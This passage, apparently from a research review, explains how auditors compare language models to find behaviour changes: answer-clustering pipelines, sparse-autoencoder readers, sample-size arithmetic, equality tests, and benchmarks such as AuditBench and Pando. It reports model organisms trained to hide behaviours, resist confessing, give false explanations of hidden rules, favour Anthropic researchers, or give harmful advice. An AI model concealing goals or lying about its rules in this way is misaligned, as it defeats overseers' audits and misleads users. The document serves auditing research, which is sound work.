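2. The pipeline replaces the models' names with a placeholder, converts each description into a vector, and clusters the vectors. "Model A is wordier" and "Model B is wordier" therefore end up in the same cluster.
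3. Gemini summarises each cluster as one testable claim.
4. The claim names the model that most of the cluster's descriptions pointed to. If that model accounts for less than 65% of them, the pipeline drops the cluster.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, use a different method. They pass both models' answers through a third model, the *reader*, and record which latents in its sparse autoencoder are active anywhere in each answer. For each latent $i$ they compute

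$$d_i = \frac{n_i^A}{N} - \frac{n_i^B}{N}$$

where $n_i^A$ is the number of model A's $N$ answers in which the latent is active. If a latent for clarifying questions is active in 300 of 1,000 answers from one model and 100 of 1,000 from the other, the difference is 0.2. A language model then summarises the latents with the largest differences.

This is a black-box comparison even though it uses a sparse autoencoder. The reader model, Llama 3.3 70B, receives only the text of the answers, so its activations would be the same if a person had typed them.

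Jiang and colleagues found that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions 20 percentage points more often than other leading models. They also compared Vicuna with LLaVA-Next, a version fine-tuned to handle images, and found a problem few people would have thought to test for: LLaVA-Next sometimes inserted stray words such as "nobody" into its answers.

They report that the reader found larger differences than language models did when asked to describe the differences, and that using the language models cost two to eight times as much. Kempf and colleagues, who improved the language-model pipeline, found the two approaches about equally good. They also changed the reader method to include the prompt, because "Yes, you should do it" means something different after a question about helping a friend than after one about hurting a friend.

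### What the two pipelines found

Kempf and colleagues ran both pipelines on answers to 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They then tested the resulting claims on 500 held-out prompts. For each claim and pair of answers, a judge (again Gemini 2.5 Flash) decided which answer fitted the claim better, if either did. The judge wasn't told which model the claim was about.

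Write $J = 1$ if the judge picks the model named in the claim, $J = -1$ if it picks the other one, and $J = 0$ if it picks neither. For a claim $h$ and $n$ pairs,

$$\text{frequency}(h) = \frac{\#\{J \neq 0\}}{n}, \qquad \text{accuracy}(h) = \frac{\#\{J = 1\}}{\#\{J \neq 0\}}$$

Frequency measures how often the claim applies, and accuracy measures how often it identifies the right model when it does. An accuracy of 50% is no better than chance.

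Jiang and colleagues scored claims by a single difference in frequency, which corresponds to frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). A claim that applies to 10% of pairs and is always right therefore scores 0.1, the same as a claim that applies to every pair and is right 55% of the time. An auditor would probably care much more about the first claim.

The comparisons covered two model organisms and two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. These are some of the claims.

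| Model named in the claim | Pipeline | Claim | Accuracy | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, trained on risky financial advice | Language model | Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 100% | 3.4% |
| | Reader | Gives counter-intuitive or potentially harmful advice, often as a simple solution | 96.5% | 17.2% |
| | Language model | Answers are much shorter | 94.2% | 82.6% |
| Gemma, trained to assume a female user | Language model | Answers are shorter and less detailed | 97.3% | 83.0% |
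| | Language model | Makes up information | 72.0% | 26.5% |
| Gemini preview | Language model | Uses tables to organise information | 96.5% | 11.4% |
| | Reader | Uses more vertical bars and hyphens to lay out tables | 95.7% | 9.2% |

Both pipelines found Qwen's harmful advice. That finding would get only 0.03 on the single score in the language-model version, compared with 0.73 for the finding of shorter answers. The two frequencies for harmful advice also differ by a factor of five because the reader's claim is broader. Because a claim's frequency depends on its wording, it is a poor estimate of how often the model misbehaves.

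Only the language-model pipeline detected that Qwen's answers had become shorter after fine-tuning, averaging 68.1 tokens, down from 495.8. The reader method may have missed this because it records whether a latent was active in an answer but not how often. It did detect the shorter answers in the Gemma comparison, through a latent that responds to the end of a text.

The claims about tables in Gemini's answers were accurate but not very informative. Kempf and colleagues confirmed by counting that the share of answers with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%, and found that the share with mathematical notation rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. Three language models rated how interesting each claim was, and both claims about tables got the lowest possible score. Across all the Gemini claims, accuracy averaged 63% for the language-model pipeline and 72% for the reader, while both averaged above 87% on the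 model organisms. Small updates to a commercial model are apparently harder to describe than narrow fine-tuning.

Neither pipeline found Gemma's assumption that its user is a woman. The training had worked, since the model showed the assumption when asked what to wear to a wedding. To find out why the pipelines missed it, Kempf and colleagues took the 57 prompts most likely to bring it out and collected 200 answers per prompt from each model. Fewer than 7% of either model's answers assumed a female user, and the two models did not differ significantly. A larger set of 513 suitable prompts gave the same result.

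Inconsistent judging may have hidden a small difference. The judge labeled one answer about packing for Morocco as assuming a female reader because it contained the phrase "especially for women", but labeled another answer with the same phrase as neutral. Two versions of Gemini, used as judges, also gave different results for which model made the assumption more often in English.

### How many answers it takes

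Each answer is one draw from a model's distribution. Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One Output*, interviewed a researcher who complained that a single output from one model could just as well have come from another. If a behaviour appears in a share $p$ of answers, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent answers is $1 - (1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance, the number of answers must be at least

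$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

| Rate of the behaviour | Answers needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 |

A behaviour that occurs in 1 in 1,000 answers has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of 1,000. Even then, the clustering pipeline would probably miss it, because a single description doesn't form a cluster. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) proposes each difference from about 20 pairs of answers and then tests it statistically on other prompts. The test guards against differences due to chance, but 20 answers have only a 2% chance of containing a behaviour this rare.

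Showing that two models differ in how often they produce a behaviour takes more answers than seeing it once. To distinguish a rate of 1 in 1,000 from 2 in 1,000 at the usual 5% significance and 80% power, a researcher needs about 23,500 answers from each model. Judging errors make the comparison harder. If 3,000 answers include three real cases, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of the others will add about 30 false ones.

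Better prompts can considerably reduce the number of answers needed to find a behaviour. Suppose 5.7% of prompts could bring out the behaviour, as with Gemma, and it appears in 10% of the answers to those prompts. Seeing it once with 95% probability would take about 520 answers to random prompts but only 29 answers to suitable ones. But choosing suitable prompts requires some idea of what the behaviour is.

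### Why a token's probability isn't a behaviour's

A researcher with access to the logits can read a token probability of one in a million from a single pass through the model. It would take about three million samples to have a 95% chance of seeing that token once. But a behaviour is usually something that many different answers have in common, and its probability is the sum over all of them:

$$P(B \mid x) = \sum_{y \in B} \prod_t p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

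Here $x$ is the prompt, $B$ is the set of answers that show the behaviour, and the product is the probability of one complete answer. *Exposing the Unsaid* (Pelossi, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) points out that models also split probability between different words for the same thing, such as "computer" and "PC", so one word's probability can understate how likely the model is to express the idea.

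Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, and they aren't. The numbers below are invented.

| First word of the answer | Probability | Share of these answers that give dangerous advice | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Generally | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.030 |
| Yes | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.018 |
| Any other word | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.004 |

The probability of dangerous advice is 5.2%, although the probability that the answer starts with "Yes" is only 2%. If fine-tuning raised the share of dangerous answers among those starting with "Generally" from 0.30 to 0.60, the probability of dangerous advice would rise to 8.2% with no change in the first-word probabilities.

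One pass gives the second column, but the third depends on everything the model might write next. There are too many possible answers to add up, so estimating the third column generally requires sampling. But if the behaviour is one short, fixed answer, such as replying "yes" to a yes-or-no question, the token probabilities give the rate directly.

### Testing whether two services run the same model

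Sometimes it is enough to know whether two models differ. A company that rents access to an open model, for example, may want to check that the provider hasn't altered it. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) collects answers to the same prompts from a trusted copy and from the provider and tests whether both sets could come from the same distribution.

According to *DiFR* (2025), which summarises the method, the test uses a measure called *maximum mean discrepancy*, with a function $k$ that compares two answers position by position:

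$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x, x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y, y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x, y)]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are answers from the trusted copy, and $y$ and $y'$ are answers from the provider. Suppose $k$ is the share of positions at which two answers have the same character. If two answers from the same source match at 40% of positions on average, and two from different sources match at 30%, the result is 0.4 + 0.4 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.2. If both sources run the same model in the same way, all three averages are equal and the result is zero, apart from random variation.

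*DiFR* also describes a test by Zhu and colleagues that takes one answer per prompt from the provider and about 100 from a local copy of the model. It scores each answer by how highly the local model ranks its tokens. If the models are the same, the provider's score is equally likely to fall anywhere among the local scores. This test needs the local model's probabilities but only text from the provider.

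Neither test describes how the models differ. They are also unlikely to detect a change that affects one answer in a thousand, because it would barely move the averages.

### Audits with equal budgets

Several studies from 2026 test black-box and white-box tools on the same task. In AuditBench, Anthropic gave an agent ordinary chat and one extra tool at a time to look for hidden behaviours. The agent wrote 25,000 tokens per investigation and then made ten guesses. With chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs.

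The three best tools were all black-box. In each, another language model wrote many varied prompts, and the agent read the results. Success rose to 58.0% when the target model continued plain text without the chat format, to 53.2% when it wrote the user's next message, and to 51.6% when it continued from a given opening. The same techniques were no better than ordinary chat when the agent wrote the prompts itself.

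White-box tools had an average success rate of 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone, on models trained on documents about their behaviour and given a milder form of training against confessing. The tools did slightly worse than chat on models given the stronger form of this training. Steering towards honesty lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%, partly because the steered models confessed to faults they didn't have.

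The best tool also depended on the behaviour. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, and the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone. A sparse autoencoder raised that to 8 by showing latents about AI governance, and two of the black-box tools raised it to 15. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and no white-box tool helped the agent find this. When this model had to write the user's messages, it invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

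The budgets were equal only in the number of tokens the agent wrote. Tool outputs did not count, so the best black-box tools could use many more answers from the target and a second model to help write prompts. Some of these tools also require control over the chat format, which a commercial service may not allow.

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) set a stricter limit in *Pando*. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules, such as approving a request only if logging is off and the risk is above 70. Every method received the same ten decisions and had to predict others. Some models had been trained to explain their rule truthfully, some to explain it falsely, and others had no training in explaining it.

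| Information besides the ten decisions | No training in explaining | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |

When the model's explanations were true, asking the model was the best method. Otherwise, the best method was *relevance patching*, which estimates how much each part of the input affects the decision. Internal evidence helped most when few decisions were available. With only three, relevance patching did about 10 percentage points better than using the decisions alone.

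Sparse autoencoders didn't help in any of the three cases. Zhong and colleagues found that the autoencoders' latents carried almost no information about which parts of the input affected the decision. A latent for "logging" can be active because the prompt mentions logging, whether or not the rule uses it.

*How to train your model organism* (2026), which studies models with hidden biases in medical reasoning, also finds that black-box auditing depends on what a model writes about itself. Audits succeeded more often on models that mentioned the bias more often in their written reasoning, with a correlation of 0.79.

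These results don't settle whether white-box model diffing works better than reading answers, because the white-box tools in AuditBench and Pando examined only the fine-tuned model. A latent for "logging" would also be active in the base model on the same prompt, so subtracting the base model's activity might remove some of the signal that made the sparse autoencoder's results misleading. Anthropic notes that an agent using Minder and colleagues' activation differences identified the subject of fine-tuning significantly more accurately than agents limited to prompting, but that advantage may depend on the strong traces left by narrow training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether a tool's advantage on implanted behaviours carries over to behaviours that arise naturally.

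### What access is worth

Users see a model's written answers, so comparing those answers can find problems that affect them directly. A model that gives dangerous advice in 3% of its answers is a problem whatever the cause. Claims about these answers are also easier to check than the label on a latent. For example, anyone can check how often a model uses tables by counting them in a thousand answers.

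Black-box comparison also works across companies, architectures and tokenizers without window expansion or a learned map. Barez and colleagues favor developing comparison tools that need only API access. An outside evaluator can use such tools before a release without asking the developer for the weights.

A little more access can make a large difference. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) looks for a task for which someone has planted biased content in a model's training data. Its first stage narrows down the task by comparing the fine-tuned model's next-token probabilities with the base model's. This requires only the probabilities of the five most likely tokens at each position. A company could provide these without releasing its weights, although doing so would make the model easier to copy.

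Looking inside a model is most justified when the model rarely writes what the auditor needs to see. Kempf and colleagues think access to Gemma's internals could plausibly have revealed its assumption about the user, but they didn't test this. An auditor with the weights could start with Diff Mining, for example. If the list it produced contained words for women's clothing, the auditor could ask both models what to wear to a wedding. A few dozen answers from each might be enough to show whether users would notice the difference.
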